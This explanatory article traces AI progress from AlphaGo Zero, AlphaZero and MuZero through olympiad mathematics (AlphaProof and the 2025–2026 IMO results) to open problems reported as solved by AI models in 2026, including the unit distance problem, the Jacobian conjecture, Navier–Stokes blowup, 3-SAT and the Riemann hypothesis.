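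*New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (Axios, 2017) quotes the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who took the result as a sign that reinforcement learning could do much better than reliance on human expertise. The 100–0 score makes this advantage look larger than it was, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. In DeepMind's tests, using a newer design for the network's layers and merging the two networks into one each added about 600 rating points. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison, since it had the same kind of network and learning algorithm but started from human games and used handmade features. The larger version of AlphaGo Zero was rated about 330 points higher. Human games were clearly unnecessary, but most of the progress since the Lee match may have come from changes other than dropping them.

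The program still relied on some built-in knowledge of Go. It used the exact rules to work out the position after each simulated move and to score finished games. It also used the fact that a Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections, which gave it eight training positions from each one.

### One algorithm for three games

Chess doesn't have Go's symmetry, since pawns move only forwards, and it allows draws. Shogi, or Japanese chess, is more complicated than chess because players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) stopped using symmetry and had the network predict the expected result instead of the probability of winning. They kept almost all the other settings the same for the three games.

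In this first report, AlphaZero beat the chess engine Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, at one minute per move. The final paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reports a more thorough test of 1,000 games, with three hours per game and additional time for each move. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, a score of about 57%, which is equivalent to a lead of roughly 50 rating points. It also won matches against a newer Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book. In shogi it won 91% of its games against Elmo, the champion program, and in Go it won 61% against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

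AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 60 million. AlphaZero was close to what Shannon and McCarthy had wanted, a program that considers only the promising moves. The two programs ran on different kinds of chips, however, so the match can't show exactly how much of the difference came from better ideas.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but 5,000 TPUs were generating its games, so the short time doesn't show that chess is easy to learn. On a single chip, the full nine hours of chess training would have taken about five years, and the 13 days of Go training nearly 180 years.

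### Planning without the rules

AlphaZero still needed a perfect simulator. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) points out that this requirement kept such planning methods from being applied directly to robotics, where nobody can write down exactly what an action will do. MuZero, the DeepMind program the paper introduces, learns its own model of what its actions will do.

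MuZero's network has three parts. The first converts the board or the screen into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move and produces the next hidden state and any points the move earns. The third takes a hidden state and gives the priors and the value. The search can therefore look many moves ahead without consulting the rules. The network is trained only to predict points, moves and results accurately, so the hidden state doesn't have to contain a picture of the board and can leave out details that don't affect those predictions.

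MuZero relied on the actual game to enforce the rules, though it is often said to have learned the games without knowing them. The game supplied the legal moves in the current position, the position that followed the move MuZero played, and the winner. Within its search, MuZero could consider illegal moves, but it soon learned to give them almost no probability, since they never occurred in its games.

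MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained it on 57 Atari video games, where its median score was about 20 times that of a human tester. In Go, MuZero kept improving when it had far longer to search than in training, but on Atari it stopped improving at about 100 simulations per move, perhaps because its learned model was less accurate there. It trained on 20 billion frames for each Atari game, equivalent to more than ten years of continuous play. A version designed to learn from less experience used 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play, and its median score was about seven times the human one.

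### Poker and StarCraft II

All the board games in this series show both players the whole position, but poker players can't see each other's cards. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that MuZero does not directly address games of this kind. A poker player can't search from a known position, and the right action depends on what the opponent can infer from it. Suppose a player bets $100 into a pot of $100. If she never bluffs, her opponent can safely fold every time, and if she bluffs too often, he can profit by always calling. When a third of her bets are bluffs, he does equally well calling or folding. A good policy must therefore choose actions at random in the right proportions. The programs that beat professionals at two-player no-limit poker by early 2017 used a method called counterfactual regret minimisation. It repeatedly calculates how much better each alternative would have done,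 which is called its regret, and shifts probability towards the alternatives with the most regret.

The video game StarCraft II adds further difficulties. Players command armies in real time, see only the parts of the map near their own forces, and choose from a vast number of actions. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, the top tier of ranked human players, in 2019. Simple self-play works poorly in this game because strategies can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and a program that learns to beat its latest copy may lose the ability to beat an older one. DeepMind therefore trained a league of programs, including some whose only purpose was to find weaknesses in the others. It also used human games for the initial training, which AlphaGo Zero had done without, so that advance did not carry over to every game.

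### A general method and a general system

AlphaZero is general in the sense that the same training method works for many games, but each trained program can play only one. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, starting from random values every time. The chess network could not play Go, and nothing it had learned shortened the training for shogi.

This is still a large advance on Deep Blue. To move AlphaZero from chess to shogi, DeepMind had to supply only the new rules, a way of representing the board and the moves, and a few adjusted settings. Silver and colleagues describe their results as a step towards "a general game-playing system that can learn to master any game". Their emphasis is on learning, and read that way the claim is reasonable for games in which both players can see everything.

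In *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's announcement of the final results, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) admit that AI systems often fail when their task changes even slightly, and they present AlphaZero as an important step towards overcoming this problem. But their experiments didn't test this, since they never changed a task after training. AlphaGo is an example of the problem. In Go, White usually gets 7.5 extra points for playing second. DeepMind had trained AlphaGo's value network for exactly that number, so to test the program in handicap games, it kept the 7.5 points and used non-standard handicap rules. A human professional can adjust to a different number before the first move. Researchers later found that unusual play could defeat even superhuman Go programs.

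The philosopher Lyre (2019), in *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?*, takes a position between these. Lyre classes Deep Blue as narrow and AlphaZero as "potentially generalizable", because AlphaZero can acquire new skills without a change in its basic design. Lyre still thinks it is a long way from general intelligence, partly because people have to specify the target it learns to reach. This is trivial in a board game, where the rules determine who has won, but much harder for a task such as tidying a room well.

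Before the Lee match, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage made a more detailed criticism in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016). He argued that nobody could infer general progress from AlphaGo's success without first allowing for hardware, data and effort. With a single GPU, AlphaGo was only slightly better than the best earlier programs, and additional hardware alone took it from amateur to professional level. It had also learned from a large collection of human games. Its team of 15 to 20 people was unusually big for computer Go and included experts on the game, whose knowledge influenced the design even where they didn't write it into the program. Brundage would have been more impressed if DeepMind had simply applied its existing Atari program to Go.

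Much of this did not apply to AlphaGo Zero, which trained without human games and beat its predecessor with a small fraction of the hardware during play. Brundage had said beforehand that success through self-play alone, or in other games, should increase people's confidence in the generality of the techniques, and DeepMind soon achieved both. The point about effort still holds, and so does the point about hardware if training is counted. A person who played ten games of Go a day would need more than 1,300 years to play the 4.9 million that AlphaGo Zero played in three days. Chollet judges intelligence by how a system acquires its skills, so for him that much practice counts against AlphaGo Zero.

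The amount of practice required also limits where the method can be used. Self-play worked in these games because a computer could play millions of them quickly and determine the winner of each without error. MuZero did not use the rules in its search, but it still had to learn from actual games. Formal mathematics is similar because a proof assistant can check any number of attempts, and DeepMind later adapted AlphaZero's method to it in AlphaProof.

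## Olympiad mathematics as an examination

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets the same six problems to school pupils from more than a hundred countries. On each of two days, pupils have four and a half hours to solve three problems. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42. An answer has to include a proof, which can run to several pages. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached medal standard with a system that searched for proofs much as AlphaZero searches for moves. The systems that reached gold standard a year later worked quite differently.

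### Turning proof into a game

A board game gives a learning program a list of legal moves, an opponent and a final score. Mathematics written in English has none of these. The next line of a proof can be almost anything, including a new object not mentioned in the problem. In self-play, the opponent improves along with the program, so the games stay challenging, but in mathematics somebody has to supply problems of the right difficulty. Only a reader who understands a proof can judge whether it is correct.

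The proof assistant Lean supplies the score. Lean keeps track of what remains to be proved, which is called the goal. The user enters a *tactic*, a command such as "use induction" or "simplify", and Lean either rejects it or works out the new goal. When no goals remain, the proof is complete. Rigby (2025), in *AlphaProof Paper*, summarises an account by Julian Schrittwieser, one of the developers of Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which treats this process as a game with tactics as its moves. A very small example looks like this:

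```
Goal: 1 + 2 + ... + n = n(n + 1)/2 for every n from 1 up
|
|-- tactic "simplify": nothing changes, a dead end
|
|-- tactic "induction": BOTH of these goals remain
      |-- n = 1: show that 1 = 1 × 2/2
      |-- n + 1: assume the formula for n, show it for n + 1
```

The first of the two remaining goals follows from arithmetic, and the second from a line of algebra. When a tactic splits a goal, AlphaProof scores the split by its hardest part, because the proof must cover every case. Minimax similarly scores a move by the opponent's strongest reply.

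Even in Lean, there are many possible moves, because a tactic can use any theorem in a large library or introduce any expression the user can write. AlphaProof therefore uses a language model as its policy. The model takes the current goal as input and generates tactics that look promising for the search to explore.

### How AlphaProof learned

People have written far fewer problems in Lean than in ordinary language, so Google DeepMind trained a version of its Gemini language model to translate about a million problems into Lean, according to the company's announcement, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). A Nature Asia press release (2025) puts the number of formal statements at 80 million. Both figures can be right, because a model can translate the same problem in many ways.

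Some translations were bound to be wrong, but a wrong translation can still be a useful exercise. If the model leaves out the word "positive" from a statement about positive integers, the new statement may be false. But AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them, and Lean can check a disproof as reliably as a proof.

AlphaProof trained for several weeks before the contest. Each time it found a proof that Lean accepted, training made the language model more likely to produce such steps, which helped it with harder problems. The verifier made this possible even when the model was usually wrong. Suppose a model solves a certain problem once in 100 tries. If it makes 500 independent tries, the probability that at least one succeeds is

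1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

or about 99.3%. On average there will be five correct proofs among the 500, and Lean will pick out exactly those five for the model to learn from. If training on them raises the success rate to 5%, the next 500 tries will produce about 25.

Real tries are not fully independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. The method also needs some successes to learn from. If the model succeeds only once in 100,000 tries, 500 tries have about a 0.5% chance of producing a success. Learning from easier problems can raise the model's chances on harder ones.

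AlphaProof used the same idea during the contest itself. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, call it Test-Time RL (reinforcement learning). For a very hard problem, the system generated millions of variants and trained on them until it could solve the original. If the problem was about all positive integers, one variant might ask only about the powers of 2. Contestants who are stuck often try special cases too, but far fewer of them.

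### The silver medal of 2024

People translated the 2024 problems into formal language by hand. Four of the problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. Lean can check a proof that (1, 1) is the only pair of numbers with some property, but something else has to propose (1, 1). According to a passage from the AlphaProof paper, quoted by a reader in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025), another version of Gemini generated hundreds of candidate answers with the help of short computer programs. The right answer was among them for all four problems, but AlphaProof proved only three.

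A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, handled geometry. It combines a language model with a symbolic engine, a program that derives facts about a diagram by applying fixed rules. The engine often can't reach the conclusion from the points in the original diagram, so the language model suggests adding another. In the contest's geometry problem, the language model added a point that made a right angle with two existing points. This created several pairs of similar triangles, which let the engine complete the proof. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the translated problem in 19 seconds. It had learned from computer-generated proofs and could solve 83% of the IMO geometry problems from the previous 25 years.

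Together the two systems solved four of the six problems with full marks on each, for a silver-medal score of 28 points, one short of gold. AlphaProof solved three of them, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. The systems solved neither of the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, and Joseph Myers, who had chaired the committee that selected the problems, graded the solutions.

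The silver medal needs qualifying as an examination result. The system solved one problem in minutes but took up to three days on others, while the pupils had nine hours for all six. People also translated the problems into formal language by hand, so the system did not have to interpret the original wording. These differences matter little to whether a machine can find such proofs. Lean checked AlphaProof's proofs, including one for the hardest problem, which hardly any pupil solved.

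### Gold in ordinary language

In 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both used general language models that read the official problems and wrote proofs in English. Developers had been improving such models through *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model writes out its reasoning on a problem with a known answer, and a program compares the model's final answer with the correct one. Training then makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Because the program checks only the final answer, the reasoning doesn't have to be translated into Lean.

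A model can reach 204 through a faulty argument and still earn the full reward, whereas an IMO grader would give that argument few points or none. In an interview with Scientific American, *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Sheryl Hsu of OpenAI said that earlier reasoning models were good at tasks with easily checked answers, and that proofs are harder to evaluate. She said the ability to grade "outputs that aren't single answers" was among the things that contributed most to the result, but she didn't explain how the grading worked.

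Developers can have one language model grade another's proofs, but when most proofs are wrong, even rare grading mistakes can let many wrong proofs into the training data. In the example above, the model produced 5 correct proofs and 495 incorrect ones. A grader that accepts every correct proof and only 2% of the incorrect ones will accept about 10 incorrect proofs, so about two-thirds of the proofs the model then learns from will be wrong.

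Varoquaux, a machine-learning researcher, argued after the silver medal that progress in both Go and mathematics depended on wins being easy to verify, and that general "super-intelligence" was therefore still far off. The 2025 results weaken this argument a little, because no program could check the English proofs with certainty, but they don't refute it. Alexander Wei of OpenAI pointed out in the same interview that mathematicians agree on what makes a proof valid far more than readers agree on what makes a poem good. This agreement gives developers an unusually clear standard to train towards.

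OpenAI's model worked for two sessions of four and a half hours, without internet access or other tools. Wei, Hsu and their colleague Noam Brown had increased the time it could spend reasoning from minutes to hours. Google DeepMind used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, which explores several possible solutions in parallel and combines them. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, say that the company also trained it on theorem-proving data, gave it a collection of good solutions to other problems, and included general tips on IMO problems in its instructions. Gemini finished within the contest's time limit.

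Both models solved the first five problems and earned 35 points, the minimum for gold. Only 26 of the 630 pupils did better. Both models missed the sixth problem, which was to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 by 2025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. Leaving the diagonal uncovered and filling both sides with strips takes 4,048 tiles, but the minimum is 2,112, and proving that nothing smaller works is harder than finding that number. According to TBPN Digest's *Human teenagers outscored Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad* (2025), 569 pupils got no points on the problem and only six solved it completely. OpenAI's model gave no answer, which Wei took as a promising sign that it could recognise what it didn't know.

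Only Google had officially entered, as Axios reported in *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). IMO coordinators, who grade the pupils' work, graded Gemini's proofs by the same criteria. OpenAI published its model's proofs and had three former IMO medallists grade them. Evan Chen, who has worked as a coordinator, explains in *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025) that the organisers draw up a marking scheme for each problem before the exam. Shortly before the contest, Myers argued in an online discussion with Buzzard (2025) that a proper comparison with pupils required these schemes, which are not public. That is a good reason to prefer Google's arrangement, but it probably made little difference here, because marking schemes matter most for incomplete solutions and OpenAI's score came from five complete ones.

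### How much the gold medals added

*We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, argues that the results gave little evidence of how much the models had improved. It relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. The five problems that the models solved were rated from 5 to 25, and the sixth was rated 50, which Chen labels "brutal". An earlier version of Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from an American contest, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The 2025 contest had no problem rated between 25 and 50, so a model much better than its predecessors could have earned the same 35 points as one that was only slightly better. The scores also could not show whether language models had caught up with AlphaProof.

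Epoch AI saw an advance in reliability. Each model submitted one solution per problem, and all five solutions were free of logical gaps. A model that succeeds once in 100 tries can be trained with a verifier, but in the exam it would have only a 1% chance per problem unless it could pick out its best attempt.

Models already available to the public did much worse, scoring below 40% on the same exam according to *MathArena* (2025). The project tests models on newly released contests so that they can't have seen the problems in training. Yet Epoch AI mentions a professor who reported a gold-level result with one of these models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by organising its attempts differently, without further training. Much of the difference therefore seems to come from how developers run a model and how long they let it work.

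The easiest problem for people concerned lines that cover a triangle of dots. If the triangle has at least four dots on each side, one of the lines must run along a side, and removing it leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. A person can see from a sketch that only the triangle with three dots on a side needs detailed study. Both models used paragraphs of algebra to prove this step, and Epoch AI suspects that they lacked spatial intuition. This did not affect their scores, because a clumsy proof earns seven points if it is correct.

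### Perfect scores in 2026

In July 2026, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company known in English as RedNote, announced the first perfect scores by AI systems at the IMO. Huawei, also a Chinese company, used a system called Celia, and Xiaohongshu used a language model called dots-note-3.0. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that AI companies received the problems after the pupils had finished and had to submit solutions within a set time. Xiaohongshu said that the rules prohibited human intervention and that the organisers graded its entry. Seven of the 666 pupils had perfect scores. Richard Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026) reports that dots-note-3.0 was the lightest of a family of three models.

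| Year | System | Points | Needed for gold | Time | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | 29 | Up to three days for a problem | Gowers and Myers |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35 | 35 | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | IMO coordinators |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 | 35 | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Three former medallists |
| 2026 | dots-note-3.0 | 42 | 29 | A set limit | IMO organisers |

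Others soon repeated the feat outside the official process. The investor Deedy Das gave the 2026 problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and all four scored 42. The price had also fallen sharply. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* describes how the company, which makes a coding assistant, ran eight models on the problems and had the proofs graded blind. The cheapest gold came from DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model that anybody can download, which earned 30 points for 12 cents. Claude Fable 5 cost about 140 times as much, or roughly $17, which is still very little for work of this kind.

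### What a score measures

The IMO is a useful test because its problems are new. The organisers keep them secret until the exam, so a model trained beforehand can't have memorised the solutions. But the problems are of a familiar type, and many thousands of older competition problems, with solutions, are available for training. In 2025 the hardest problem that the models solved asked about a function that satisfies a divisibility condition for all positive integers. Trying prime numbers is the obvious approach and leads to a solution, and both models took it. Solving such a problem takes more than recall, since the solver still has to complete the argument without a mistake, but it doesn't show that the solver could invent a method.

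AlphaProof trained on millions of problems, far more than any pupil, and by Chollet's standard this counts against it as it did against AlphaGo Zero. It was also narrow, because it could only prove or disprove statements in Lean. By contrast, Wei announced that OpenAI's language model had reached its 2025 result without a "narrow, task-specific methodology", in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. A mathematics exam can't confirm this, and Google's tips and collected solutions show that some of the preparation for 2025 was task-specific. Das's test is better evidence for Wei's view, because at least some of the models in it were general products that people also use for programming and writing.

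Entrants with the same time limit can have very different resources. If a company runs 1,000 copies of a model for four and a half hours, the copies do 4,500 hours of work in total, or more than six months without a break. The coordinators can't tell from the proofs how much computing was used. Luong and Lockhart note that the IMO confirmed that Gemini's solutions were complete and correct but did not validate the system or the process behind them. The question mattered less by 2026, since 12 cents does not buy an enormous amount of computing.

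Medals are also a poor measure of progress from year to year. DeepSeek's 30 points in 2026 would have fallen five short of gold in 2025. With only six problems, luck matters as well. A model with an 80% chance of solving each problem will get a perfect score about 26% of the time, so one perfect score doesn't show that a model can reliably solve every problem. Luck is a less likely explanation when several models get perfect scores on the same exam, but the exam then no longer distinguishes between the best models.

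Wei also measured progress by how long the problems take people. Language models had gone from school exercises that a good mathematician solves in seconds, to contest problems that take about 10 minutes, to IMO problems that take an average of 90 minutes each. Research problems can take years. IMO contestants also know that every problem has a solution that a well-prepared pupil can find with school-level methods, whereas a mathematician working on an open conjecture may not know whether it is true.

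## Open mathematical problems solved in 2026

In 2026 AI systems settled several famous questions in mathematics and computer science, some of which had been open for decades.

| Month | Question | Answer | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Can points in a plane have far more pairs at distance 1 than a square grid gives? | Yes | Outside mathematicians |
| July | Is the Jacobian conjecture, about reversing polynomial maps, true? | Not in three or more dimensions | Hand calculation and proof assistants |
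| September | Can a fluid under a smooth force reach unlimited speed in a finite time? | Yes | Lean |
| October | Does the logic problem 3-SAT need exponential time? | No | Lean |
| November | Is the Riemann hypothesis, about prime numbers, true? | Yes | Lean |

Constructing one suitable object was enough to settle each of the first four questions: an arrangement of points, a map, a flow and an algorithm. The Riemann hypothesis is a statement about infinitely many numbers, so it needed a proof that covered them all.

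### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Ten points spaced one unit apart in a row give nine pairs. A large square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n pairs, since most points have four neighbours at distance 1 and every pair involves two points.

A grid gives more pairs at distance 1 if its spacing is less than 1. Between points with whole-number coordinates, twelve different steps have length 5: four along the axes, such as (5, 0), and eight slanting ones, such as (3, 4). Shrinking the grid until those steps have length 1 gives about 6n pairs. Some lengths arise in even more ways, and the best choice gives n to the power 1 + C/log log n pairs, where C is a constant. The term C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent a fixed amount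 above 1.

In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, some arrangement of n points has at least n^(1+δ) pairs one unit apart, for some fixed δ > 0. Will Sawin of Princeton showed that δ can be 0.014. The gain matters only for enormous sets of points, because n^0.014 doesn't reach 10 until n is about 10⁷¹. The true rate of growth is still unknown, because the best upper limit, n^(4/3), which dates from 1984, is well above this lower bound.

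The grid's many steps of equal length come from the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The step (3, 4) corresponds to 3 + 4i, which equals (2 + i)². The model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems with richer symmetries, and it used established theory to show that the systems it needed exist. Specialists in algebraic number theory knew that theory well but had not expected it to apply to distances in a plane.

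OpenAI's staff came across the result while testing a new general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős's problems. They had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or aimed it at this problem. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper, in which Timothy Gowers called it "a milestone in AI mathematics". Daniel Litt, quoted in Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026), considered it the first autonomous AI result that was exciting in itself.

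Mathematicians also described the limits of the result's originality. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Jacob Tsimerman said that machines can pursue known methods for longer than people can without getting overwhelmed. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, said the model hadn't invented anything fundamentally new. Several experts added that a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have been more valuable than a counterexample, since such proofs usually require insights that apply elsewhere. Thomas Bloom gave "a moderated yes" to the question of whether people now understand discrete geometry better, because the proof shows that number theory can contribute more to the subject than mathematicians had suspected.

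### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes some numbers and produces equally many new ones by adding and multiplying. Squaring, for example, is reversible near 3, because different numbers close to 3 have different squares. It is not reversible as a whole, because −3 and 3 both have the square 9, and it is not reversible near 0, where its derivative is zero. For maps of several variables, the counterpart of the derivative is a quantity called the Jacobian. The Jacobian conjecture was that if the Jacobian is the same non-zero number everywhere, which makes the map reversible near every point, then the map is reversible as a whole.

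The counterexample fits on three lines. It sends (x, y, z) to the point with coordinates

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, the last coordinate of the image is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, and the other two coordinates take a little longer to check.

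Finding the map was much harder than checking it. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog, What's new, explains why brute force would probably have failed. The Jacobian of a map of this degree could have about 1,300 nonconstant terms, all of which must cancel, but each of the map's three formulas has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

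Tao also describes a geometric explanation that people worked out afterwards. A cubic polynomial with roots 1, 2 and 3 can be split into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways, depending on which root belongs to the linear factor. Multiplying the factors therefore sends three different pairs to the same cubic. But a small change in the cubic moves its roots only slightly, so one can still tell which root belonged to the linear factor, and the multiplication is locally reversible. It remains surprising that a suitable set of these pairs can stand in for ordinary three-dimensional space.

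Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the counterexample on X in a message that Monash Lens used as its headline, *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*. According to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the company's model Claude Fable with work leading to the map. It is unclear from this how much of the idea came from the model. Ramos and his co-authors confirmed that the map is correct using Isabelle, a proof assistant independent of Lean. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

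### What OpenAI proved about fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, treating it as continuous instead of as a collection of molecules. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters to predict the weather. For about 90 years nobody knew whether the speed of a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth could grow without limit in a finite time, even though viscosity tends to smooth the motion. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

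The official statement of the Navier–Stokes problem lists four results, any one of which would settle it. Statements A and B say that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, in infinite space and in space that repeats periodically. C and D say that a flow can break down in those two settings, and they allow a smooth outside force. OpenAI's system proved C and D. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* constructs, for any viscosity, a flow that starts at rest and whose speed grows without bound as time approaches 1, while its energy stays bounded. The force acts only within a limited region and for a limited period.

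This would be easy if any force were allowed, because one could write down a flow that breaks down and then calculate the force the equations require. That force would normally become infinite at the moment of breakdown. The difficulty is to find a flow whose acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms become infinite but cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth.

OpenAI's flow is a vortex that spirals inwards and escapes along its axis, becoming thinner and faster. With time τ left before the breakdown, its radius is roughly proportional to τ^(1/2), its height to τ^(1/2 − h) and its speed to τ^(−1/2 − h), where h is a fixed number below 1/100. Its energy depends on volume times speed squared, or

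τ^(3/2 − h) × τ^(−1 − 2h) = τ^(1/2 − 3h)

If h is 0.005, the speed rises about 1,070-fold as τ falls from 1 to a millionth, but the energy of the core falls by a factor of about 810.

Momentum does not balance in the ring where this core meets the calmer fluid outside, and an outside force would have to be infinite to correct the imbalance. The proof instead adds rapid ripples to the ring. Their velocities average to zero around it, but the fluid moving outward has more spin than the fluid moving inward, so the ripples produce a net transfer of momentum that cancels the infinite part of the imbalance.

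### How 10,000 agents found the flow

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives an unusually full account of the work. On 1 September, the company's researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They set a new internal model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The model ran as many *agents*, copies that could run code, read stored web pages and message each other. Some groups tried to prove that fluid flows stay smooth, and others that they can break down.

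Nearly 100 agents first solved an easier problem in about 50 hours, showing that a fluid without viscosity, which obeys the Euler equations, can break down with no outside force. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and used Codex, the company's coding tool, to pass the most useful ideas between groups. The successful group, which had about 10,000 agents working at once, had a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, formalised and verified it in Lean in 17 more hours. Bubeck estimated that the computing cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

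The rumour turned out to concern Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. With help from several companies' models, they had proved that a smooth force can make three simpler kinds of flow break down, including flows that obey the Euler equations. Their strategy came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, explains that the strategy builds a flow in stages, each adding a finer ripple that brings the flow closer to breaking down but hardly changes the force. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already proved that a smooth force can break down one of the three kinds, flow through a porous material, but for the Euler equations they had obtained a breakdown only with a force that wasn't smooth.

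Quanta Magazine reports that both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on this earlier work. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before its release, but that it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Either way, people supplied a good deal besides the problem statement, and the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper acknowledges a joint effort.

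### The version without a force

Scientific American wrote in September that the Clay problem was solved as written, but not as many experts imagine it. The two versions differ in whether they allow an outside force, which OpenAI's method depends on.

*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) reports that on 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a proof that the Navier-Stokes equations can develop a singularity without an external force. They used a computer to find a flow that almost repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. The Lean version, roughly 600,000 lines long, assumes that a suitable numerical flow exists and checks only the reasoning that follows. *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 21 November that the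 pair had not yet released the numbers describing the flow, so outsiders could not yet check that assumption.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is a logic puzzle with n yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions that involve three variables each, such as "A or B or not C". Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps, so each extra variable doubles the work. Faster methods exist, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis was that with any method, the work must grow by at least some fixed percentage per variable. Computer scientists had used this assumption to argue that many other problems are hard.

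In October an AI from OpenAI found an algorithm that breaks this limit. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the algorithm came with a Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic also published a refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and says an internal Claude model found the central algorithm without human input. Neither result settles P versus NP, the Millennium problem that asks whether the work can grow as slowly as a fixed power of n. A quantity such as 2^√n grows more slowly than any exponential but still overtakes every fixed power.

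### The Riemann hypothesis

There are 78,498 prime numbers below a million, and a standard formula, the logarithmic integral, predicts about 78,628. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is equivalent to saying that the error in this formula never grows much faster than the square root of the number being counted up to. At a million, the square root is 1,000 and the error is about 130. The generalized hypothesis gives similar control over the primes in evenly spaced sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ...

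On the day the unforced Navier–Stokes proof appeared, Alpöge also released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which he had produced with an internal AI model and which existed only in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the 17-million-line proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed the result with his own computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He also confirmed a 76,000-line version that appeared five days after the original.

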